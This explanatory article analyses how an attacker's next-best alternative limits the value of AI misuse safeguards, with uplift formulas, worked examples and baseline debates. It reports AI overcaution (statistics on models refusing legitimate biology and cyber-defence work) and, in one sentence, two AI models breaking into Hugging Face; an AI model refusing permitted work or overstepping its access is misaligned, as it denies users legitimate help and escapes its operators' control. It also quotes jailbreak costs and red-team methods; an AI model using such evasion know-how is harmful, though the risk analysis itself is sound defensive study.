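# Estimating an attacker's next-best alternative when setting AI safeguard strength

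## What is an attacker's next-best alternative, and why does it matter for AI safeguards?

AI developers restrict what their models will do for people who want to build weapons, break into computers or run covert propaganda. The harm a restriction prevents depends on what a blocked person does next. They can try to get round it, use another model, pay someone with the right skills, work from published sources, or stop. The option they would choose is their next-best alternative. Researchers in biosecurity and cybersecurity try to estimate it because a restriction that only sends an attacker to an equally good tool has many drawbacks and few benefits.

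OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a refusal and what followed it. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile social media comments and complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the operators had likely used Chinese models run on their own machines. OpenAI found small quantities of one of the campaign's hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

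It's hard to say what the refusal achieved. It may have delayed the campaign by some days, made the plan worse, or changed nothing. A developer normally loses sight of people who go elsewhere, and OpenAI learned this much only because the user returned. Measuring the refusal's effect would also require comparing the actual campaign with the one ChatGPT would have helped to plan, which nobody observed.

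### The terms

A safeguard is a measure that stops or slows harmful use of an AI model, such as ChatGPT's refusal to plan the Takaichi campaign. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe the kinds they expect leading developers to use:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers are separate automated filters that check each request and each answer, and block the ones they flag.
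- Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open a new account.
- Account bans cut off people who keep making suspicious requests, and in egregious cases the developer also reports them to the authorities.
- Bounties pay outsiders to report ways round the other safeguards.
- Patching feeds each weakness that comes to light back into the training of the model and its filters.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a gentler variant. When a filter flags a biology question to Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, a less capable model answers instead.

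Evasion cost is the time, money or skill an attacker must spend to get harmful help despite the safeguards. If a hired tester needs forty hours to get past a filter, the filter's evasion cost is forty hours for someone of that tester's ability. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers measure it in roughly this way, by plotting the time each tester spends against the number of harmful requests they get fulfilled. Evasion cost is a useful measure of safeguard strength because an attacker's other options also take time and money, so a developer can compare them directly with evading the safeguards.

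Those other options are substitutes, which are any resources that can do some of the model's work for the attacker, such as a hired expert, another model, existing software or published literature. In the Takaichi case the substitutes probably included open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and modify. One example of an open-weight model is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users of such models can remove the safety controls. A substitute rarely has to do all of the model's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different models at different points in their work, together with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

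Displacement is a blocked attacker's move to another method, target or tool. For example, a fraudster who loses a chatbot account might go back to buying ready-made phishing pages. Some things are hard to replace from any written source because they depend on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to convey in writing, such as keeping a cell culture free of contamination.

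Uplift is how much better an attacker does with an AI model than in a stated comparison case without it. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and 20 of another 100 complete it with only the internet, the model's uplift over the internet is ten percentage points. The internet-only group is the control arm, the group in a trial that works without the model being tested.

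A baseline is the situation against which a model's effect is measured. In that trial, it was a novice with a search engine. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI or includes only the models of a fixed past year. For example, a tester might compare a new model with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most useful AI models already available, so the tester might compare the new model with the best open-weight model of the same month. Researchers disagree about which baseline is right.

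Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total, including that baseline. If a type of attack would kill 100 people a year in expectation, and a new model raises that to 103, the marginal risk is three deaths a year and the absolute risk is 103. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to give good evidence about totals.

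People who write about uplift don't always say what they are comparing against. In August 2026, Anthropic explained significant uplift as giving an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defined uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Help that a criminal could also have gotten from a rival company's model would count as uplift only under the September definition.

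### Capability, uplift and harm prevented

People arguing about AI misuse often confuse three quantities: what a model can do, how much it helps a person, and how much harm a safeguard on it prevents.

A test score measures a model's capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cited a result in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. That result doesn't show what a person without laboratory experience could do with o3. They might lack the tacit knowledge to use a correct answer, or they might have found the answer without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the latter point about models available at the time, which could produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens that was already on the public internet.

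A model can also give real uplift while a safeguard on it prevents very little. Suppose an attacker would succeed 4% of the time with books and a search engine, and 12% of the time with a very capable model. The developer then adds a filter to the model that nobody can get past. If the attacker's next-best alternative is books and a search engine, the filter cuts the chance of success from 12% to 4%. If the alternative is an open-weight model that gives an 11% chance, the filter cuts it only to 11%, even though the filtered model's test scores are the same in both cases.

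*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small experiment from September 2026 in which several models were asked a harmless question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The molecular biologist who graded the answers gave two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85% each, ten points more than Anthropic's earlier Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. With only one question and one grader, the experiment doesn't show how well open-weight models would help with a weapon. It does show that when a capable model refuses a question, the person asking can still get a good answer from another model.

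Conversely, if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offers an attacker biological help that no other source provides, then a safeguard that works prevents most of the harm the model could otherwise add.

### Different attackers, different alternatives

No single next-best alternative exists for a given model, because attackers start with such different skills and resources.

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice can search the web, read papers and perhaps run an open-weight model, but can't easily judge whether what they find is correct. They could realistically give up, so Clymer and colleagues treat the time a novice will devote to an attempt as something to estimate. A safeguard that uses up enough of that time may end the attempt.

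A trained person, such as a biology graduate or a working security tester, already has some of what the model offers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that free tools for finding and testing software flaws existed long before language models, and a trained person knows how to use them. For such a person, a model may mostly save time.

A funded team can buy what it lacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sorts cyberattackers into levels from OC1 to OC5, and in its scenarios attackers at higher levels have more options. An OC1 attacker sends phishing messages. In one OC2 scenario, the attacker buys stolen credentials, and at OC5 the attacker conducts espionage with malware that changes its own code.

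States employ their own experts. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judges that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The Takaichi campaign is near this end of the range, since OpenAI describes an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. That case doesn't show that refusals are useless against a lone novice, who has no such operation to fall back on.

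AI is making these types harder to tell apart from the outside. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against many victims. It judges that a year earlier each campaign would have needed many skilled operators. Anthropic had reached a similar view in June based on 832 banned accounts. The company picked the September cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attackers are. They do suggest that an attack carried out with a model's help may reveal little about the skill the attacker would have without it, which is the skill that matters when estimating alternatives.

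### What stronger safeguards cost

Developers need to consider an attacker's alternatives because strict safeguards have drawbacks, the most visible of which is refused legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Models that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to filters reacting to alarming vocabulary. They don't regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe, so some of those refusals may be defensible.

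Computer defenders face the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition and found refusals in 12.2% of them, although every request was legitimate. Requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for equivalent requests without such words.

Safeguards affect some users much more than others, and an average doesn't show this. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. The model was therefore close to unusable for biologists, even though most customers rarely encountered the safeguards.

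Anthropic spent several weeks loosening its biology filter, which involved rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter. In August it reported that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model had fallen by about 85%, though professional biology research remained blocked. The company's alternative to launching with the stricter safeguards had been to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Williams and colleagues add that developers may fear falling behind competitors who spend less on safeguards, though they also think a reputation for safety can win customers.

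Users who are refused can also switch to another model. In July 2026, two OpenAI models went out of control and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Soni and Singh reported that AI models declined to help with the defensive work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open model did the work instead. When users leave, the developer loses business and can also lose information. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of an open model cannot, by default, see how people use it, so an attacker who switches to one may no longer be visible to anyone.

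### How marginal risk became a policy idea

The practice of comparing a model's risk with that of existing alternatives grew out of the debate over open models in 2023 and 2024. Critics warned that once a model's weights were public, anyone could misuse it and no developer could recall it. Defenders replied that much of the feared harm was already possible. A December 2023 policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies".

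Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a procedure in February 2024. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. Next, the analyst gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said the gaps left those studies insufficient to show added risk but did not make them wrong.

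In a preliminary assessment, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as considerable for fake sexual images and low for automated discovery of software flaws. The second rating is now dated, as by June 2026 Axios was reporting two security evaluations that put GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at tasks including vulnerability discovery. Kapoor and colleagues had expected such estimates to change as models and defences improved, and they acknowledged that their framework could not weigh added risk against the benefits of a release.

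Others soon noticed how much depends on the choice of baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favoured using marginal risk for threats that AI worsens rather than creates, but found it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whose. In a June 2025 report requested by California Governor Gavin Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning any risk AI models bring beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

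A model can look dangerous compared with a pre-AI baseline, such as a search engine, but unremarkable compared with a post-AI baseline, such as the closed models in the 2023 brief. Developers have since adopted the term "marginal risk" without agreeing on which baseline to use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the term's use as widespread and inconsistent. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) noted that most evaluations of open-weight models still did not systematically compare them with existing tools and proprietary models.

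## How does a safeguard's value depend on the attacker's alternatives?

Suppose a tester needed forty hours to get past a filter. To work out how many attacks the filter prevents, a developer also has to estimate how many people would try, how long they would keep going, and how well they would do without the model. Clymer and colleagues combine these estimates in what they call an uplift model, which is part of their safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the paper, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the link from test results to risk estimates as the paper's key contribution.

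Their example is a hypothetical developer worried about novices who try to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

### From testers' hours to expected damage

The first input comes from a red team, a group the developer pays to attack its safeguards. Each tester tries to get the guarded model to answer a set of harmful requests. A grader scores each answer by how much of the unrestricted model's help it contains, and the tester moves on once the score is high enough. The result is an evasion-cost curve, which gives the hours needed to get any number of requests fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues want this curve to err towards making evasion look easy, so they choose testers with more skill than a novice, let them begin with the easiest requests, and pay a bonus to those who get furthest. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the time an attacker would lose to them.

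Experts on the threat supply most of the other inputs, partly from tests of what the model can do.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| T, with density f_T(t) | Time an attacker puts into an attempt, and how common each amount of time t is | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI assistant deployed | Experts |
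| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the assistant deployed without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unrestricted assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| r | Number of requests made so far | A counter |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading the safeguards to get r requests fulfilled | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success with the safeguards on | Equation 4 |

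R stands for expected damage per year, and U for the uplift the guarded assistant provides. The four equations, as Clymer and colleagues print them, are:

(1) U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

(2) R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f_T(t) dt

(3) R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integral in equation 3 averages the chance of success over attempts of every length, giving more weight to more common lengths. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

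Equation 4 incorporates the red team's work. Suppose a novice makes three harmful requests a day, so that 30 requests take ten days with the unrestricted model. If evading the safeguards for those 30 requests adds 15 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 25 as on day ten without safeguards. The safeguard delays every attacker and stops those who run out of time.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold set in advance, and it keeps testing afterwards because someone may publish a way around the safeguards. When Clymer and colleagues simulate that event with sample numbers, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards collapse, so a developer that responds within one month has time to act.

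### A misprint in the baseline

Equation 2 can't be right as printed. It is supposed to give the risk with no assistant deployed, but it contains p_pre(t), the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues define p_none(t) for this purpose, but it appears in none of the four equations.

The slip matters to anyone who copies the formulas. With p_pre(t) in equation 2, equation 1 compares a guarded assistant with an unguarded one. Evasion can only slow an attacker down, so the answer would be zero or negative for every safeguard, including a useless one, and every assistant would pass. The corrected equation is:

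(2, corrected) R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can adjust all of them to err on the side of caution. The assumptions are:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
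3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unrestricted assistant, but spend more time on evasion.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing meaningful from more.

The first has some support for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that experts the company consulted thought models could help mostly with long processes that need repeated interaction. Clymer and colleagues concede that their method is hard to apply where a few requests could do serious damage.

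The second assumption, that the number of attempts is fixed, is more doubtful. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks by individuals and very small groups, and lets AI change how many people try. In a scenario where a future AI coaches people through both laboratory work and planning, the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could make a virus in a laboratory rises from about 1% to 11%. The yearly rate at which they try also doubles, from roughly 0.03 to 0.06 per million. If Righetti is right that easier attacks attract more attempts, a good safeguard also keeps some people from trying, and a model with a fixed number of attempts underestimates its value. That effect would be smaller if an equally helpful substitute were easy to find.

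The fifth assumption matters most for an attacker's alternatives, because it rules out leaving.

### Where substitutes enter

Once equation 2 is corrected, substitutes can affect the result only through p_none(t), the chance of success with "no AI assistant" deployed. An expert could read "no AI assistant" as a world without AI or as a world missing only this developer's assistant, and the estimate can differ greatly between the two readings.

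Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) favour something like the first reading, defining harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what "conventional tools already enable". Clymer and colleagues don't choose between the readings, but they let the red team use other AI models, since real novices would have them. A developer could therefore count rival models when measuring how fast testers get past its filters, and leave them out when estimating what a novice could do without its assistant. Both choices raise the uplift estimate. That may be acceptable for a safety case, which is meant to be cautious, but it's a poor way to measure what a safeguard achieves.

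Even if the experts include every substitute, the model assigns a safeguard the same value no matter how good the attacker's next-best alternative is. This is because the damage a safeguard prevents is the risk from the unrestricted assistant minus the risk from the guarded one, and neither term contains p_none(t).

### When evasion costs more than leaving

Under Equation 4, the attacker keeps using the guarded assistant however long evasion takes. If evasion took ten years, the predicted chance of success for someone with only six months would drop to almost nothing, even if that person could have succeeded in five months from textbooks. Uplift would then be negative, which would make sense only if the assistant's existence prevented the attacker from using textbooks.

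Letting the attacker leave fixes this. The repair below is a new derivation and doesn't appear in Clymer and colleagues' paper. Let p_alt(t) be the chance of success in time t by the best route that avoids the guarded assistant, whether that is another model, hired help or no AI at all. An attacker with time t takes whichever route gives the better chance:

p_best(t) = the larger of p_post(t) and p_alt(t)

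This replaces p_post(t) in equation 3, and p_alt(t) replaces p_none(t) in the corrected equation 2. Uplift can no longer be negative. The same choice is open to an attacker when the assistant has no safeguards, so the damage a safeguard prevents, V, becomes:

V = a × D × ∫ [max(p_pre(t), p_alt(t)) − max(p_post(t), p_alt(t))] f_T(t) dt

The second term in the brackets can never fall below p_alt(t), however strong the safeguard is. V therefore has an upper limit:

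V_max = a × D × ∫ max(p_pre(t) − p_alt(t), 0) f_T(t) dt

A safeguard can prevent at most the uplift that the unrestricted assistant would have given attackers over their next-best alternatives. Once no attacker gets more from the guarded assistant than from their next-best alternative, strengthening the safeguard prevents nothing more.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a similar idea to study whether developers should release model weights. In the paper's analysis, someone denied a model can pursue several other routes at once, such as theft or a competitor's release, and gets the capability when the first one succeeds. The routes are independent, and each has a constant chance of success at each moment, so two routes that would each take two years on average take one year on average together. The repaired formula assumes the attacker picks a single route at the outset, so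 it overstates what a safeguard can prevent when attackers can pursue several at once.

It also leaves out attackers who combine models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a proprietary model can add to an attacker's abilities even where open-weight models are generally as good, for instance because it runs faster or comes with better tools. The attackers OpenAI described, who used different models at different points in their work, may have done so for reasons like these. An analyst could add another curve for attackers who use both kinds of model, if the data were available.

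The limit can also understate a safeguard's value, because attackers don't know in advance how long each route will take. A filter can delay them further if they spend hours failing to get past it when they would have been better off leaving immediately.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real model. Imagine 100 attackers who differ in how long they will persist:

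- 50 will spend at least 100 hours.
- 40 of those will spend at least 120 hours.
- 25 will spend at least 160 hours.
- 5 will spend at least 400 hours.

An attack takes 100 hours with the unrestricted model, 160 with a substitute, and 400 without AI. Any attacker who puts in the required hours succeeds. With no safeguards, 50 attackers succeed.

A safeguard that takes 20 hours to evade raises the total time an attacker needs from 100 hours to 120. Forty attackers succeed instead of 50, so the safeguard prevents ten successes. If evasion takes 60 hours, the guarded model requires 160 hours in total, the same as the substitute, and the safeguard prevents 25 successes. Raising the evasion time to 100 or 1,000 hours prevents no more, because the 25 attackers who are willing to spend 160 hours use the substitute.

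Without the substitute, attackers' only alternative would be to work without AI. If evading the safeguard took 300 hours or more, only the five most persistent attackers would remain, so the safeguard would prevent 45 successes.

The useful strength of a safeguard is therefore at most the time the next-best alternative takes minus the time the unrestricted model takes. This limit is 60 hours with the substitute and 300 hours without it.

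Without the repair, Equation 4 would leave out the cap. If the developer made evasion so slow that nobody had the patience for it, the equation would predict no successes, even though five people could succeed without AI and 25 could with the substitute.

How p_none(t) is read can change the conclusion of a safety case. With the same numbers, 40 attackers succeed if evading the filter takes 20 hours. That is 35 more than in a world without AI, but only 15 more than in a world with the substitute. If evasion takes 60 hours, the increase is still 20 over the world without AI, but zero over the world with the substitute. A developer that had promised to add no more than ten successes would then have kept its promise only if p_none(t) is read as including the substitute.

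Evading a real safeguard can take far less time than the caps in this example. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says it takes about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests. A novice would presumably need longer. Whether five hours is far from the useful maximum depends on how much slower the attacker's next-best alternative is, which can't be learned by testing the safeguard alone.

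### Who is able to switch

So far either everyone could use the substitute or nobody could. Suppose instead that 40% of the attackers can use it, and that they are as persistent as the rest. With a very strong safeguard, ten of the 25 attackers who will spend 160 hours (40%) succeed through the substitute. Of the five who will spend 400 hours, the three who can't switch (60%) succeed without AI. That makes 13 successes, so the safeguard prevents 37 of the original 50.

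| Evasion cost | Successes prevented if all can switch | If 40% can switch | If none can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 hours | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 300 hours or more | 25 | 37 | 45 |

For a very strong safeguard, each additional ten percentage points of attackers who can switch reduces the number of successes the safeguard prevents by two. An analyst who thought 10% could switch would expect it to prevent 43 successes, and one who thought 90% could would expect 27. The share who can switch makes no difference for the first 60 hours of protection. Two developers who disagree completely about substitutes could therefore both be right to build those 60 hours, and their disagreement would matter only for the next 240 hours.

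The safeguard's value also depends on which attackers can switch, not just the overall share. If the 40 who can use the substitute include all 25 willing to spend 160 hours, the strong safeguard prevents only 25 successes. If they include none of those 25, it prevents 45. The more persistent attackers could easily also be the more technically skilled, which would make the first case more realistic.

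Averages can also mislead when applied to evasion time. Suppose half of the attackers find a published way round the safeguard and lose no time, while evading it would take the other half 120 hours. The average evasion time is 60 hours, which in the table prevents 25 successes. But the first half succeed as if there were no safeguard and the second half switch to the substitute, so the safeguard prevents only 12 or 13. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a range of possible times instead of a single number, which allows for such differences.

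The cap also differs between attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. Such a model may be no substitute for those many users, so strong safeguards elsewhere keep their value, while the cap may be low for highly motivated actors. Some attackers may already have reached the cap in fraud. AISI found that "uncensored" open-weight models gave noticeably more help with fraud than models with safeguards, although current text models gave limited help overall.

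In the baseline case, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries who are denied an AI model take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and that opportunists have almost no other route. About 61% of the sophisticated adversaries would then have a substitute after a year, while nearly all the opportunists would still be held back. Commey also assumes that ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years, so a restriction can delay them more than the adversaries it targets. Commey stresses that this doesn't make release the better policy, since misuse by opportunists or irreversible losses can outweigh the delay to defenders.

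Expert forecasts of what safeguards achieve should be read with the attacker's alternatives in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts on the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With countermeasures it fell to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. These countermeasures included a requirement that leading models be closed, and screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The experts were therefore judging safeguards in a world without leading open-weight models, which is closer to the last column of the table than to the first.

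### Money, quality and the risk of getting caught

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports the results of running the same automated attacks on four leading models. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Covering every domain tested would cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

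If all four models were equally useful for some attack, doubling the cost of evading Fable 5's safeguards would make no difference to an attacker who could evade Grok 4.5's for $58. FAR.AI expects refused attackers to try several models, and concludes that overall security depends greatly on the most weakly guarded model they can reach. Its test measured how well the safeguards held, but not how useful each model would be to an attacker. Stronger safeguards on the other models could still help if the most weakly guarded one were much less capable.

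One developer's safeguard can therefore raise the value of another's. If the substitute in the worked example is also a guarded model, and its developer makes its safeguard take 40 hours longer to evade, an attacker using the substitute needs 200 hours instead of 160. The cap on the first model's safeguard then rises from 60 hours to 100.

Open-weight models replace access fees with spending on computing, engineering and checking the output, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on finding and fixing software flaws. The paper recommends comparing the total cost of reaching a fixed level of quality. An analyst can do this for an attacker by converting money into hours. If the substitute requires $1,000 of computing and the attacker values an hour at $25, the computing adds the equivalent of 40 hours and again raises the cap to 100. The conversion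 fails for someone who doesn't have $1,000, because that person can't use the substitute at all.

Evading a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse, which equation 4 leaves out. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some evasion methods cut a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that methods that weaken a model this much are unlikely to help an attacker. Other methods do less damage, and the company expects attackers to look for them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore asks developers to report both how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how well the model performs afterwards. In the example, suppose evasion takes 20 hours and the attacker then needs 130 hours of work with the weakened model instead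 of 100. The attacker loses 50 hours in total, which is most of the cap, but a red team that recorded only evasion time would report 20.

The risk of getting caught affects which route an attacker chooses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between making harmful use harder and making it costlier "compared to relevant alternatives", for example through a credible threat of punishment. If an attacker would give up 20 hours to avoid the chance that a monitored account leads to arrest, monitoring deters them as much as 20 more hours of evasion would, and they will tolerate 20 fewer hours of evasion before switching to another route.

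Monitoring also stops some attackers outright, so a stronger safeguard can backfire by driving attackers to an unmonitored substitute. In the earlier example, 40 attackers persist long enough to get past the 20-hour safeguard. If monitoring they didn't expect catches half of them in time, 20 succeed. If the developer then raises the time needed to evade the safeguard above 60 hours, the 25 most persistent attackers move to a substitute that nobody monitors, and all 25 succeed. In this example, the stronger safeguard lets more attackers succeed whenever monitoring would have caught more than 37.5% of the original 40. The result depends on attackers who ignore the risk of detection and on a substitute that carries none, so it is a possibility to check for and not a general argument for weak safeguards.

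The cap doesn't apply to defences that work whichever route the attacker takes. Clymer and colleagues note that preparing society for attacks can make them less likely to succeed, with or without AI, or less damaging when they do. In the example, 25 attacks still succeed at the cap, and strengthening the model's own safeguard further can't reduce that number. A measure that stopped half of all otherwise successful attacks would cut it to 12 or 13. The DNA screening in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is one such measure, since a supplier can check an order without knowing which model, if any, advised the customer.

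## Should a model be compared with a world without AI or with the models already available?

In the worked example, the same guarded model added 35 successful attacks or 15, depending on the baseline. Both figures are correct, so a developer can make the model look more or less dangerous by choosing which one to report.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reviewed the safety policies that AI developers had adopted and found that developers were inconsistent in specifying whether they used a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the most helpful AI models already available, while a pre-AI baseline leaves them out.

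The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described its members' practices in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk without safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with current tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled something that existing tools, including other companies' leading models, did not. Amazon compared its models with public research and "existing tools", which Williams and colleagues think might include other models.

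Even pre-AI baselines differ in how much AI they allow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates baseline risk without any use of language models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons partly by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023, where an attacker could already use a chatbot.

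*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, lists four baselines in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Older industries often limit total risk instead. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, regardless of other manufacturers' safety records.

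European transport regulation uses a relative standard, known by its French initials as GAMAB, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. GAMAB allows no increase in danger, whereas an AI developer may accept a small one. The two cases also differ because a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model adds to those attackers already have.

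### The case for comparing with available models

A restriction that changes no outcome has drawbacks and no benefit, but it can look useful when compared with a world without AI. In the worked example, that comparison would give a figure of 45 successes prevented by a perfect safeguard, but the actual number is 25 because attackers can switch to the substitute.

A fixed baseline also becomes less informative as the world changes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats evolve for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became cheaper and more people attempted attacks, the increase would appear in a simple comparison with 2023 as an effect of AI. Once models have moved well past the 2023 level, every new model fails the comparison, including those that give attackers nothing new. The Forum adds that a developer would struggle to keep to a fixed standard while others released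 models with weaker safeguards.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the research organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, applies similar reasoning to releases of model weights. A model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and less intensive testing for those that only match them.

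A post-AI baseline should describe the help attackers can actually obtain from existing models, given the effort of evading safeguards, and not just what those models are capable of. Suppose an attack using the only existing model takes 100 hours, plus 300 hours to evade its safeguards, and five of 100 attackers will persist that long and succeed. If another company releases an equally capable open-weight model with no effective safeguards, 50 will succeed. The release adds 45 successful attacks without advancing capabilities.

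Comparing a model with those already available is hard. Williams and colleagues note that companies may keep their safeguards confidential, and that published test results may be incomplete or impossible to compare. A developer also has to repeat the comparison whenever a rival releases something better. An analyst with a pre-AI baseline can instead use historical records, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does with past attack rates and case studies. Those records will become less useful for this purpose as more of the recorded attacks involve AI.

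### How small increases add up

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that a moving one can conceal a large increase in risk. Suppose attackers succeed 100 times a year, and developers agree not to release any model that would raise that number by more than 15% compared with the best model already available. If five releases each raise it by 10%, all of them meet the limit, but attackers then succeed about 161 times a year.

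| Release | Successes per year | Increase over previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

Every release stays within the limit, but together they raise attackers' success by 61%. By an eighth release, the total would be more than double the original number. If the baseline had been fixed at the start, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

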